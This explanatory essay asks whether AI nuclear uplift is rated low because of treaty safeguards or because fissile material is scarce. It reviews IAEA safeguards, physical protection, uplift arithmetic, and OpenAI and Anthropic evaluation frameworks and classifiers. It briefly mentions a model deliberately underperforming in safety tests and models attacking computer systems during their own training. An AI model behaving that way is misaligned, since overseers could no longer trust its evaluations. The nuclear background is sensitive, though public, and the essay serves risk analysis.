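# Why AI nuclear uplift is rated low: treaty safeguards or scarce fissile material

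## Fissile material, the treaty that controls it, and AI uplift

AI companies test whether their models could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Most of the concern is about biological and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons get a lower rating because developers and the outside experts who review their work mostly think an AI system would add little to anyone's chance of building one. Is that because treaty safeguards work, or because fissile material is hard to get?

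AI nuclear uplift may be rated low because of treaty safeguards and related controls, or because fissile material is scarce. The controls include a treaty that nearly every country has joined, international inspections, export licences and guards around the stores. The material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in a usable amount, and producing either takes an industrial effort, so good advice alone isn't enough to build a weapon. The two explanations lead to different expectations about the future, because governments can choose to leave the treaty or cut guard forces, but uranium would still be hard to enrich unless better technology made it easier.

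People in the field often give both reasons at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from an industry body of AI developers, attributes the lower risk to "inherent physical barriers and mature security frameworks", which it contrasts with the situation in biosecurity and cybersecurity. It identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than dangerous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. Access might be difficult because the material is well guarded, or because little of it exists and few people can make more.

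### Uplift

Uplift is how much an AI system increases the ability of a person, group or state to cause a harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model therefore gives no uplift when it recites a passage that the user would otherwise have found in a library.

Absolute uplift measures how many percentage points the AI system adds to the chance of success, and relative uplift measures the factor by which it multiplies that chance.

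Suppose 100 people try to mend a washing machine with the manual and a search engine, and 40 succeed. Another 100 equally handy people have the same resources plus a chatbot, and 60 succeed. The absolute uplift is 20 percentage points and the relative uplift is 1.5. Now suppose the motor has burnt out and replacements are almost impossible to find. The chatbot increases the share of people who get the machine running from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. The relative uplift is now 3, but the absolute uplift is only 0.2 percentage points.

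Someone could therefore report that the chatbot triples the chance of success, and someone else that it makes hardly any difference, and both would be right. A low rating for nuclear uplift makes most sense as a claim about absolute uplift: without the motor, instructions don't get anyone far. (Where the harm is a nuclear explosion, of course, a fifth of a percentage point could still be worth worrying about.)

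The example also leaves open why the motors are so scarce. Shops may need a licence to sell them, or only a handful of factories may be able to make them. The chatbot's effect might look the same in both cases until someone abolishes the licence.

### Why a weapon needs fissile material

A nuclear explosion is a very fast chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, the split releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split further nuclei. Only certain isotopes of heavy elements can keep this reaction going. Isotopes are versions of an element that differ in their number of neutrons.

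The glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, describes fissile isotopes as those that split when struck by neutrons of any speed, including slow ones (IAEA, 2022). The important examples are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which needs fast neutrons to split it, so a lump of natural uranium will not explode however large it is. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces.

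In debates about weapons, "fissile material" usually means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and nobody can make a nuclear explosive without fissile material. Uranium-233, which reactors can produce from thorium, is a third and much rarer option. There are two main ways to obtain fissile material.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass. Uranium enriched to less than 20% uranium-235 is called low enriched uranium, which most power reactors use as fuel. At 20% or above, it is called highly enriched uranium. The separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of enrichment effort, which depends on how much uranium a plant processes and how much it changes the proportion of uranium-235.

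In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant separates this plutonium and the leftover uranium from the fission waste in the highly radioactive spent fuel. Separated plutonium takes considerably less time and effort to turn into weapon parts than plutonium still in spent fuel.

Both kinds of plant have civilian uses. They are part of the fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining through enrichment and reactor use to the storage or reprocessing of spent fuel. An enrichment plant can supply a power station, and a reprocessing plant can recover plutonium for use as reactor fuel. Much nuclear diplomacy exists because other countries can't infer an owner's intentions from the plant alone.

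The IAEA plans its inspections using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. The current figures are 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, 8 kg of plutonium, and 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The gap between 8 kg and 10 tonnes gives a rough sense of how much more making a weapon depends on processing than on simply owning uranium.

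The IAEA's significant quantity is a planning figure, although people often mistake it for the least material a bomb requires. It allows for losses during manufacture, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. He argues that if the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which an underfunded agency could hardly afford, so any change becomes a political fight among its member states. Budgets as well as physics therefore help keep the figure where it is. Moore also sees an arguable gap in the system if a state could divert enough for a weapon while staying under the current threshold.

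### The treaty and the inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has only eleven articles.

The treaty centres on a bargain between the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and all the others. The five are the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them. The other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept inspection of their peaceful nuclear work. In return, they keep the right to nuclear energy and share in the exchange of equipment and know-how, and every member undertakes to negotiate in good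 faith towards disarmament.

The treaty does not forbid a member from enriching uranium or separating plutonium for peaceful purposes. A member may also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Safeguards are the IAEA's inspections and accounting, meant to detect a state's diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each state keeps accounts of this material, and inspectors check them by measuring material, taking samples, fixing seals and reviewing surveillance records. The agency says it cannot offer absolute assurance and aims instead for credible assurance. It expects the risk of early detection to deter some governments.

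For 2024 the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verification activities in the field across 190 states, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular items. The five nuclear-weapon states volunteer civilian facilities, and the agency chooses among them. North Korea's programme is growing without any IAEA oversight, according to The New Indian Express' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*.

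A comprehensive agreement legally covers undeclared material too, but for a long time inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared. The IAEA then learned that some states with comprehensive agreements had undeclared material and activities at undeclared sites, and during the 1990s it began strengthening the system. The IAEA's account of the reform explains that some of the new measures, such as environmental sampling and satellite imagery, fell within its existing powers. Others needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 was created to provide.

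The Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access so that it can look for undeclared activity. A state that adopts it opens its whole fuel cycle to the IAEA, from uranium mines to nuclear waste. Inspectors can also enter any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice, according to the IAEA summary of the protocol. States choose whether to adopt it, but it binds them once it enters into force.

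Even when a country has the protocol, the agency must evaluate the country as a whole before it can conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a response to the IAEA's safeguards report for 2025, the agency had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still working on it for another 63. The statement also records that inspectors could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared.

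The NPT bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce fissile material, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved comes under safeguards. Two groups of supplier countries have turned this rule into lists of controlled items. The Zangger Committee, which began meeting in 1971, keeps a "trigger list" of items whose export requires safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has its own trigger list and also covers dual-use goods, meaning equipment, materials and software that have ordinary industrial uses but could also make a major contribution to a weapon. Governments apply the lists through their own export licences.

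### Inspectors watch states, guards stop thieves

Physical protection is the guards, barriers and procedures a state uses to protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ideas behind it. "Defence in depth" means several independent layers of security, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the next. The layers should detect an intruder and then cause enough delay for an armed response to arrive. A "graded approach" puts the heaviest security around the most sensitive targets, above all material usable in a weapon.

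Category I, the strictest class of rules for guarding nuclear material, starts at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in unirradiated highly enriched uranium. These thresholds are a quarter and a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantities, the amounts the agency uses to plan its inspections.

Safeguards and physical protection address different threats, but they are easy to confuse, partly because "safeguards" sounds like a word for guarding things. An IAEA inspector checks whether a government has told the truth about its nuclear material. If a gang breaks into a store at night, the inspector is probably in another country and would have no power to stop the theft, though the accounts might show the loss afterwards. Guards are there to prevent theft, but they answer to the state or to an operator it licenses, so they would not stop a government that decides to use its own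 material for a bomb.

A store of fissile material can pass every safeguards inspection despite having a weak fence, and a government with something to hide can still guard its material well. The military stocks of the nuclear-weapon states are outside safeguards altogether, so physical protection is the control that keeps thieves away from them.

The obstacles an AI user faces therefore depend on who the user is. A small group is unlikely to be able to produce fissile material, so it would have to steal or buy some. The Frontier Model Forum's findings mostly concern people in that position, since they came from expert workshops in 2025 on theft and sabotage at civilian sites. A government can try to make the material, but it has to master enrichment or reprocessing and deal with inspectors and export licences. Guards only partly explain why theft is difficult, since there would probably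 be many more stores to guard if highly enriched uranium were easy to make.

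## How to tell a physical barrier from an institutional one

A physical barrier is a difficulty that would remain if every rule, inspector and guard disappeared, such as the work needed to enrich uranium. An institutional barrier, such as a treaty, an inspection, an export licence or a guard force, exists because people maintain it. We can tell them apart by asking how hard it would still be to get a weapon if all the institutions were gone, and how many people the rules alone would stop if the technical difficulty were gone instead.

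Suppose a mountain has cliffs on every side and a ranger at the bottom who checks permits. Of every 100 people who want to climb it, the ranger turns away 90, and nine of the ten who get past him fail on the cliffs. One person reaches the top. If the ranger retires, ten do. If he stays but someone builds a staircase, ten also do. With neither ranger nor cliffs, all 100 would get there. The question of which one really keeps people off the summit has no good answer, since each cuts the number tenfold. But if the ranger is about to retire, it makes sense to ask how many people the cliffs would stop without him.

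Without any institutions, producing fissile material would still be too hard for almost any small group, but existing material would be unguarded, and a group that found a store of it could skip the industrial effort. NERAC's *Technological Opportunities to Increase the Proliferation Resistance of Global Civilian Nuclear Power* (2001), a report by advisers to the US Department of Energy, put the world's civilian stockpiles of separated plutonium at more than 200 tons. That is well over 20,000 of the IAEA's significant quantities, at 8 kg each.

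If the institutions stayed in place but a kitchen appliance could enrich uranium, guards at the existing stores would hardly matter, because nobody would need to steal from them. Export officials could try to restrict the appliance or natural uranium, but inspectors would have a very large number of homes to check. The NPT would still restrain governments that feared exposure or valued their reputation, but not terrorist groups, which aren't parties to it.

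Physical barriers, as the term is used here, include organisational problems, though the word fits them imperfectly. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who once advised the US State Department, argued in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the hard part of building centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, is now knowing how to run a research and development programme. He thinks internal politics, bureaucracy and culture held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Inspectors did not cause those problems, so they would remain if inspections ended.

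Specialists in civilian nuclear power draw a similar line between "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" barriers. *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011), the National Research Council's summary of a US workshop, describes intrinsic barriers as technical aspects of a nuclear system, such as the type of material it uses. Extrinsic barriers are mostly non-technical, such as treaties and safeguards. Both terms describe how well a system resists misuse by the state that owns it, so they don't cover theft.

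Engineers generally want both physical and institutional barriers. The IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project* (2012) starts from the principle that a new nuclear energy system should have several of each throughout its life. According to the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL, 2019), the designers of older systems did not build in resistance to diversion or theft, and some of these systems rely on institutional measures to prevent them.

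### Four hard cases

When a centrifuge part is hard to buy because its makers need an export licence, the buyer faces an institutional barrier. If governments abolished the licence, a willing manufacturer could ship the part the next day. A government that had to make the part itself would face a physical barrier.

Licensing also depends on physical difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* points out that making centrifuges takes materials, parts and precision machine tools that aren't available everywhere. These goods are unusual enough for governments to monitor the trade in them, whereas licensing wouldn't work for something as common as ordinary screws.

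Sources disagree about how hard it is for a state to make centrifuges without the imports that licences control. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. If he is right, licences would slow such a state but not stop it. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation, suggests otherwise, reporting that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and concentrated on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. That evidence doesn't quite refute Kemp, because a government in a hurry may buy something it could eventually have learned to make.

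A guarded store of highly enriched uranium looks like a simpler case, because without the guards and locks a thief could carry the material off. Producing it may have taken years of industrial work, but the thief doesn't have to repeat that work. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, call access to material the main bottleneck for a non-state group and explain that most of it sits behind armed guards and fortified barriers. For a thief, then, fissile material is scarce largely because the people who hold it restrict access to it.

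Physical scarcity still makes the guards' job easier. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, observes that a country with fewer sites to defend can protect each of them better for less money. He considers the number of sites more important than the tonnage, because a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is only slightly more dangerous than one with enough for ten. Scarcity doesn't guarantee good security, though. At the time, some research reactors that used highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence.

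The size of an enrichment plant is harder to classify as a barrier. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's contrast between an early enrichment effort that used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit and a later centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria. A very large plant is easy to see, but its size doesn't stop the owner from enriching uranium. Size is an obstacle only if someone notices the plant, recognises what it is and persuades a government to act.

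The workshop summary has the same problem. It lists difficulty of detection as an intrinsic barrier but adds in brackets that it "also has extrinsic aspects". Detection takes money and some idea of where to look. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* explains that the sharpest satellite images cover only small areas, and analysts don't always know where to point the camera. Sensors that search the environment for traces of nuclear work might help, but *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* reports that nobody has deployed a robust system of this kind.

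*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) attributes past success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to the difficulty of acquiring fissile material and the visibility of large nuclear plants. Visibility helped only because someone was watching, so this explanation doesn't support the claim that physics alone has kept nuclear weapons rare.

Secret weapon designs are initially an institutional barrier, because a government could declassify a design and remove the barrier for everyone who could read the document. Without the document, a would-be builder has to repeat some of the original research, and that work is a physical barrier. Secrecy is also unusually hard to restore, because a government can't make people forget what they have read the way it can rehire guards it dismissed.

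Classification probably matters less for a crude device than for a modern weapon. Lackner and Kara think a non-state group probably couldn't make a modern weapon but might make a crude one from public information. Bunn cites a 1977 US government study that reached a similar conclusion about a small group with no access to classified literature, provided it had the fissile material. Publishing every secret design might therefore make little difference to a group that wanted a crude bomb but had no uranium.

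In each of these cases, some of the apparent scarcity comes from institutions. Over time, institutions can also affect how much fissile material exists. Removing the guards tomorrow wouldn't change the amount, but if the treaty disappeared for thirty years, more governments might build plants to produce more. Today's scarcity therefore partly reflects decisions that governments made while the treaty was in force.

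Money also affected those decisions. NERAC noted in 2001 that governments had declassified the basic technology of reprocessing many years earlier, yet only a few industrialised countries used it commercially. Enrichment capacity already exceeded demand, and new plants were expensive. A country can decide against making fissile material simply because it would lose money, even without a treaty or technical obstacle.

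### Multiplying the chances

A group that ends up with a usable weapon has to get through several steps, and the overall chance is the product of the chances at each one:

chance of a weapon = chance of an attempt × chance of obtaining material × chance of building a device × chance of not being stopped

Each chance assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Bunn's model has a similar structure, but he divides the second step into theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, purchase on a black market and a gift from a state. He also includes delivery and detonation. For states, William Charlton of Texas A&M University offered the National Research Council workshop a formula that multiplies the likelihood of an attempt, the chance of success without timely detection, and the consequences.

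This example uses invented numbers and starts with 20,000 attempts, so the chance of an attempt is already accounted for. An AI system raises the chance of building a device from 0.1 to 0.3, and half of the groups that build one are stopped before they can use it. The chance of obtaining material is either 0.001 or 0.01.

| Chance of obtaining material | Groups that obtain it | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift per attempt |
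|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 200 | 10 | 30 | 3 | 0.1 percentage points |

The same AI system gives a threefold relative uplift in both rows, but the absolute uplift is ten times larger when material is easier to get. A developer could therefore correctly find that a model adds almost nothing to the absolute risk, and that finding could become outdated because a government cut the guard force protecting its material.

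The arithmetic is the same whether the 0.001 comes from guards, the difficulty of enrichment or both. The source matters only when one of these barriers changes. Guards could become less effective within months, while a new enrichment plant might take years to add to the supply.

Absolute uplift depends heavily on how low the chance of access is. Bunn's illustrative figures imply a 20% chance that an attempt to get a weapon or material succeeds, a 40% chance of then producing a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplied together, these give a 5.6% chance of a detonation per attempt. If an AI system doubled the 40% to 80%, absolute uplift would be 5.6 percentage points, compared with 0.1 in the more generous row of the table.

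Bunn presented his figures in 2006 as one plausible set and stressed that they were very uncertain. Some of the figures look high, since terrorists did not appear to have instigated any of the successful thefts he knew of. But anyone who accepted his figures could hardly call nuclear uplift negligible because material is hard to get.

The example also limits AI's effect to the building step. If the same system doubled the chance of obtaining material too, the relative uplift would be sixfold.

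### When the steps affect each other

Multiplying the chances of success at each step is always valid if each chance is correct for groups that have completed the earlier steps. It fails when someone changes one chance and assumes the others will stay the same.

The number of attempts is the clearest example. Bunn expects many groups to try when they think they have a decent chance. If news of a helpful AI system doubled the number of attempts in the first row of the table, there would be six successes instead of three, although the uplift for each attempt would be unchanged. Better security can discourage attempts. In one of Bunn's examples, upgrades halve the success rate of thefts and cut that of black-market purchases by 40%, and groups make 20% fewer attempts. The chance of nuclear terrorism over ten years then falls from 29% to 14%.

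The few groups that obtain material are also unlikely to be typical. A group capable of robbing a well-guarded store may also have technical skills, so its chance of building a device without AI could be well above 0.1. AI would then add less than the table suggests. But a group that simply bought stolen material might need a lot of technical help.

How a group gets material also affects its chance of being stopped later. Bunn suggests that an open assault on a store could provoke a search so intense that the attackers would have little chance of finishing a bomb, while an undetected theft by an employee might give the group far more time to build one.

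The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) explains that a government can change its route to a weapon as it learns to avoid safeguards or acquire technology covertly, and that the resources it commits depend on how much it wants the weapon. Making one route ten times harder won't reduce the total risk tenfold if the government can switch to another. The study concludes that a highly motivated and technically capable state can overcome the barriers.

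### Other reasons for a low rating

Someone could rate nuclear uplift low without relying on either kind of barrier. One reason is that the information is already public, so a model that repeats it adds little. This would hold even if plutonium were plentiful and unguarded. On this view, AI hardly changes the chance of building a device, whereas on the scarcity view, AI could help a lot but few groups would obtain the fissile material they need to benefit.

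Rules do little to control information that is already public. The Government of Canada's archived guide to export controls, for instance, exempts technology in the public domain. But public information can still be hard to use. Lackner and Kara warn that public records about nuclear facilities are too extensive and technical for most human adversaries to exploit without a machine's help. An AI system that interpreted these records could provide uplift without revealing anything secret.

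Another reason for caution about high ratings is that developers can't easily test for the danger. The Frontier Model Forum explains that companies struggle to design tests or decide what result should worry them without realistic information about threats and weak points, much of which is sensitive or classified. Governments can help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told WIRED (*Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*) that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had tested Claude in a Top Secret environment. Where nobody has run such a test, the uplift should be recorded as unknown rather than low.

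Finally, very few people may want a nuclear weapon. Bunn thought that in 2006 only one or two terrorist groups had both the interest and enough capability to have some chance of success, and that arguably none had before the late 1980s. Scholars disagree about how real the threat is. *Advanced Reactors and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cites evidence of al Qaeda's willingness to cause wide damage, but also an article in which Christopher McIntosh and Ian Storey reject the idea that modern terrorists would use a nuclear weapon. If hardly anyone tries to get one, AI will cause few additional nuclear attacks, though it might still help the rare group that does try.

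A group may lack interest in nuclear weapons because the material seems out of reach, and turn to other weapons instead. Institutions can also influence whether governments want a bomb. Kemp told MIT News that most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not build weapons. He attributed this partly to their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation, and partly to international norms, including the NPT. Such governments could be able to make a bomb and still decide against it, until a serious threat to their security changed their minds.

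## What AI developers and reviewers say about nuclear uplift, and why

An AI developer could worry less about nuclear weapons because fissile material is hard to get, the useful information is already public, or hardly anyone wants a bomb. Developers' published documents show which reasons they rely on, though some documents give none.

A low rating is also easy to confuse with no published rating. A developer may not have assessed nuclear uplift, or may have assessed it without publishing the result. In either case, readers can't tell whether the uplift is low.

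OpenAI once rated nuclear risk but then stopped. Anthropic has had the US government test its models for nuclear risk, but the results aren't public. The Frontier Model Forum makes the clearest claim that nuclear risk is lower than biological risk.

### How OpenAI stopped rating nuclear risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced the company's process for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. It put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats into one category, known as CBRN. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

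The category had four risk levels. A low-risk model was about as useful as a textbook or search engine. A medium-risk model gave experts meaningful help in creating a known threat. A high-risk model could enable someone with introductory undergraduate training to create a known threat, or help an expert develop a new kind. A critical-risk model could let anyone create a known threat. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

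In one 2023 remark, OpenAI distinguished between the weapons by their material requirements. It said that putting CBRN threats within reach of people with basic training would require drastic action, especially for biological and chemical risks, because their material requirements are "not as onerous". OpenAI didn't say why nuclear material is harder to get, and the remark is equally consistent with armed guards and the difficulty of enrichment.

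A single score for four kinds of weapon is a poor measure of a model's usefulness for making any one of them. A model that could guide a student through making a chemical weapon would score high even if it were useless to someone building a nuclear bomb.

Nuclear advice alone would also have been unlikely to reach the high level. The test was whether the model enabled someone to create a threat, and a student with perfect instructions still can't build a nuclear weapon without fissile material. A model could therefore give excellent nuclear advice and stay below the threshold, but the same model would cross it if the student found a supplier of fissile material.

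OpenAI did test nuclear help separately while this framework was in force. For the 2024 system card of its o1 model, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI brought in nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics. A senior member of its national security team found them, looking for a range of experience in industry and government. They worked with a version of o1 that OpenAI hadn't trained to refuse dangerous requests, since refusals would have hidden the model's knowledge. OpenAI also tested o1 on sets of 222 and 87 questions.

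Tests like these can show what information a model can provide and how well it helps with planning, but not whether someone using it would end up with a weapon, because nobody in the test has to obtain any material. They are mainly useful for estimating the chance that a group that already has fissile material could build a device.

### Why nuclear risk became a research category

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta of its *Preparedness Framework* with version 2, which separates "Tracked Categories" from "Research Categories". OpenAI sets thresholds for tracked risks, measures its models against them and prepares safeguards before a model crosses one. Research categories cover risks that might cause severe harm but don't meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking.

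Biological and chemical threats stayed in the tracked group, alongside cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological threats became a research category. A risk must meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it:

- Plausible: someone can identify a way in which frontier AI would lead to the severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
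- Severe: the harm could kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) couldn't produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

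OpenAI doesn't say, in its list of research categories, which of these criteria nuclear threats fail. The harm from a nuclear explosion in a city is clearly severe and effectively instantaneous. An attack by a terrorist group would probably count as net new, since no such group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. Governments have built them without AI, so a state programme might fail that criterion unless AI made it much cheaper or enabled a state to succeed that otherwise couldn't.

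That leaves plausibility and measurability, and the difference matters. OpenAI may have judged that AI is unlikely to lead to a nuclear attack, perhaps because nobody who wants fissile material can get it, or it may have found only that it can't test for the danger.

Difficulty of measurement seems the more likely reason for OpenAI's 2025 change. OpenAI describes two kinds of research category, one for risks that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously and one for risks that don't cause harm directly but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks. A model that deliberately underperforms in safety tests fits the second description, but nuclear help doesn't. The change is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI considers nuclear uplift small, because a risk that can't yet be measured rigorously could still be large.

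### "While remaining undetected"

OpenAI defines the nuclear part of the category as a model's ability to enable or significantly speed up "the development of or access to a nuclear threat while remaining undetected". If a model reached that point, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards and consult the US government about what else to do.

OpenAI's definition assumes some institutional controls are in place, although OpenAI doesn't name them. If inspectors, intelligence agencies and guards all stopped work, every secret programme would go undetected, and the definition's phrase about remaining undetected would no longer exclude anything.

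The definition covers gaining access to a weapon as well as developing one, so a model that helped someone steal a weapon could meet it. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't regard making fissile material as the only route.

Read strictly, though, the definition leaves out a government that openly withdraws from the NPT and then uses AI to build weapons, as well as a gang that shoots its way into a store. OpenAI may not have meant to exclude either. Perhaps it considered a hidden programme the most worrying case, since nobody gets a chance to intervene.

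A test of how much a model helps secret nuclear programmes stay hidden could give a low result because controls are very weak. Suppose inspectors would discover 80 of 100 secret programmes, and a model helps 20 of those 80 stay hidden. The number of hidden programmes doubles from 20 to 40. Without inspectors, all 100 would stay hidden with or without the model, so the model would add nothing to their secrecy, even though the world would be more dangerous.

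### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2026

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in May 2026, when it published a second framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

The new document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers nuclear attacks and accidents, among other risks. It also sets a much lower bar for harm, which a single incident can meet by causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But it doesn't define what would count as dangerous nuclear help. OpenAI sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers, but the middle tier refers only to biological and chemical threats, and the top tier gives only biological examples.

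The company says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and tests biological capabilities first because biological threats could be more severe. That priority depends partly on how bad an attack would be, which is separate from how hard it would be to carry out.

OpenAI's reasons specific to nuclear weapons are that making one takes a great deal of classified information and expertise, and that a builder would face "significant physical barriers", namely access to fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. It also argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment.

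Some of these barriers would remain however the law changed, because expertise would still take time to acquire and the engineering would be no easier. Fissile material and specialised equipment are physically hard for a government to make, but the barriers to stealing or buying them are largely institutional. OpenAI's explanation leans towards physical barriers, but less so when applied to a thief.

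OpenAI gives legal controls as part of the reason it can't study the subject properly, but doesn't say they would stop someone building a weapon. It also doesn't mention the NPT, IAEA inspections or armed guards in this passage. The only institutional barrier to building a weapon that it names is the classification of information.

OpenAI thus claims that nuclear weapons are very hard to make and that it can't fully study how much a model would help. If they are hard enough to make, a low rating could be justified even without a full study. Suppose only one group in 1,000 can get fissile material. Even if a model made every other step certain to succeed, at most one group in 1,000 would end up with a weapon, and working that out requires no secret information.

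Still, this ceiling is only as reliable as the estimated chance of obtaining material, which OpenAI doesn't give. Using Bunn's illustrative 20% chance of getting a weapon or material would raise the ceiling to 20%. A model that helped groups obtain material would raise it further.

### What happens when OpenAI can't rule out a danger

As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

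OpenAI took a similar approach to biology in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with its new flagship model. Astra scored above OpenAI's warning thresholds in three of four biological tests for the High level when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution, although it suspected that two of those tests had become too easy to be informative and accepted that laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

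The cautious rule needs a threshold, and OpenAI hasn't set one for nuclear weapons, so its difficulty in studying them can't trigger the rule. Doubt about biology can lead straight to stronger safeguards, but OpenAI responds to doubt about nuclear weapons with more research and talks with national security officials. That may be a sensible use of effort if fissile material really is too hard to get, but it means the lack of a nuclear rating isn't the result of the test used for biology.

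In biology, outsiders also have published test results to examine. OpenAI reports that Astra got 55.8% of 322 virology troubleshooting questions fully right, compared with an average of 22.1% for human experts. Critics can argue about whether such results predict real danger, since answering multiple-choice questions is different from making a weapon.

OpenAI rated Astra in the three categories it had tracked since April 2025. It put the model at Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical threats, and below High for AI self-improvement. Nuclear threats weren't among the categories, so OpenAI gave Astra no nuclear rating.

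The categories may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), attributed the coming changes to a cyber incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to Astra's possible hacking abilities. OpenAI was concerned about models that attack computer systems, including during their own training and testing, and didn't mention nuclear weapons in the announcement.

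### Anthropic's tests and its nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, hasn't published the results of its Top Secret tests of Anthropic's Claude models. It might have found a serious danger or nothing of interest. The secrecy is understandable, since someone trying to build a weapon could learn what to ask from a detailed account of where a model helped.

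Anthropic and the agency then built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic reported that in tests on conversations written for the purpose, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms.

In other words, it missed about one worrying conversation in 20. The perfect record on harmless conversations is harder to interpret. If the true rate of false alarms were one in 1,000, a test on 300 harmless conversations would probably show none, but a million real conversations about power stations, cancer treatment and history homework would produce about 1,000. Real users may also phrase things differently from the test conversations, especially if they have something to hide.

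None of these figures measures uplift, because a classifier could catch every dangerous question even if the model had no useful answers to them. Anthropic could have built the classifier because of what the tests found or as a precaution.

Two outside experts raised doubts in WIRED's article on the project. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, questioned what the government's tests could show, because a reassuring result might mean only that Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear information. She thought such a result, combined with common nuclear knowledge, was a poor basis for a classifier.

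Khlaaf's objection suggests another explanation for low uplift. The model may give poor advice because its training data didn't include the important material. That barrier is institutional, since it depends on governments keeping documents secret and on developers not training on them. It would also be much easier to overcome than the difficulty of enriching uranium. But her objection is about what the tests can establish, and it doesn't show that a better-informed model would be dangerous in the hands of people who have no fissile material.

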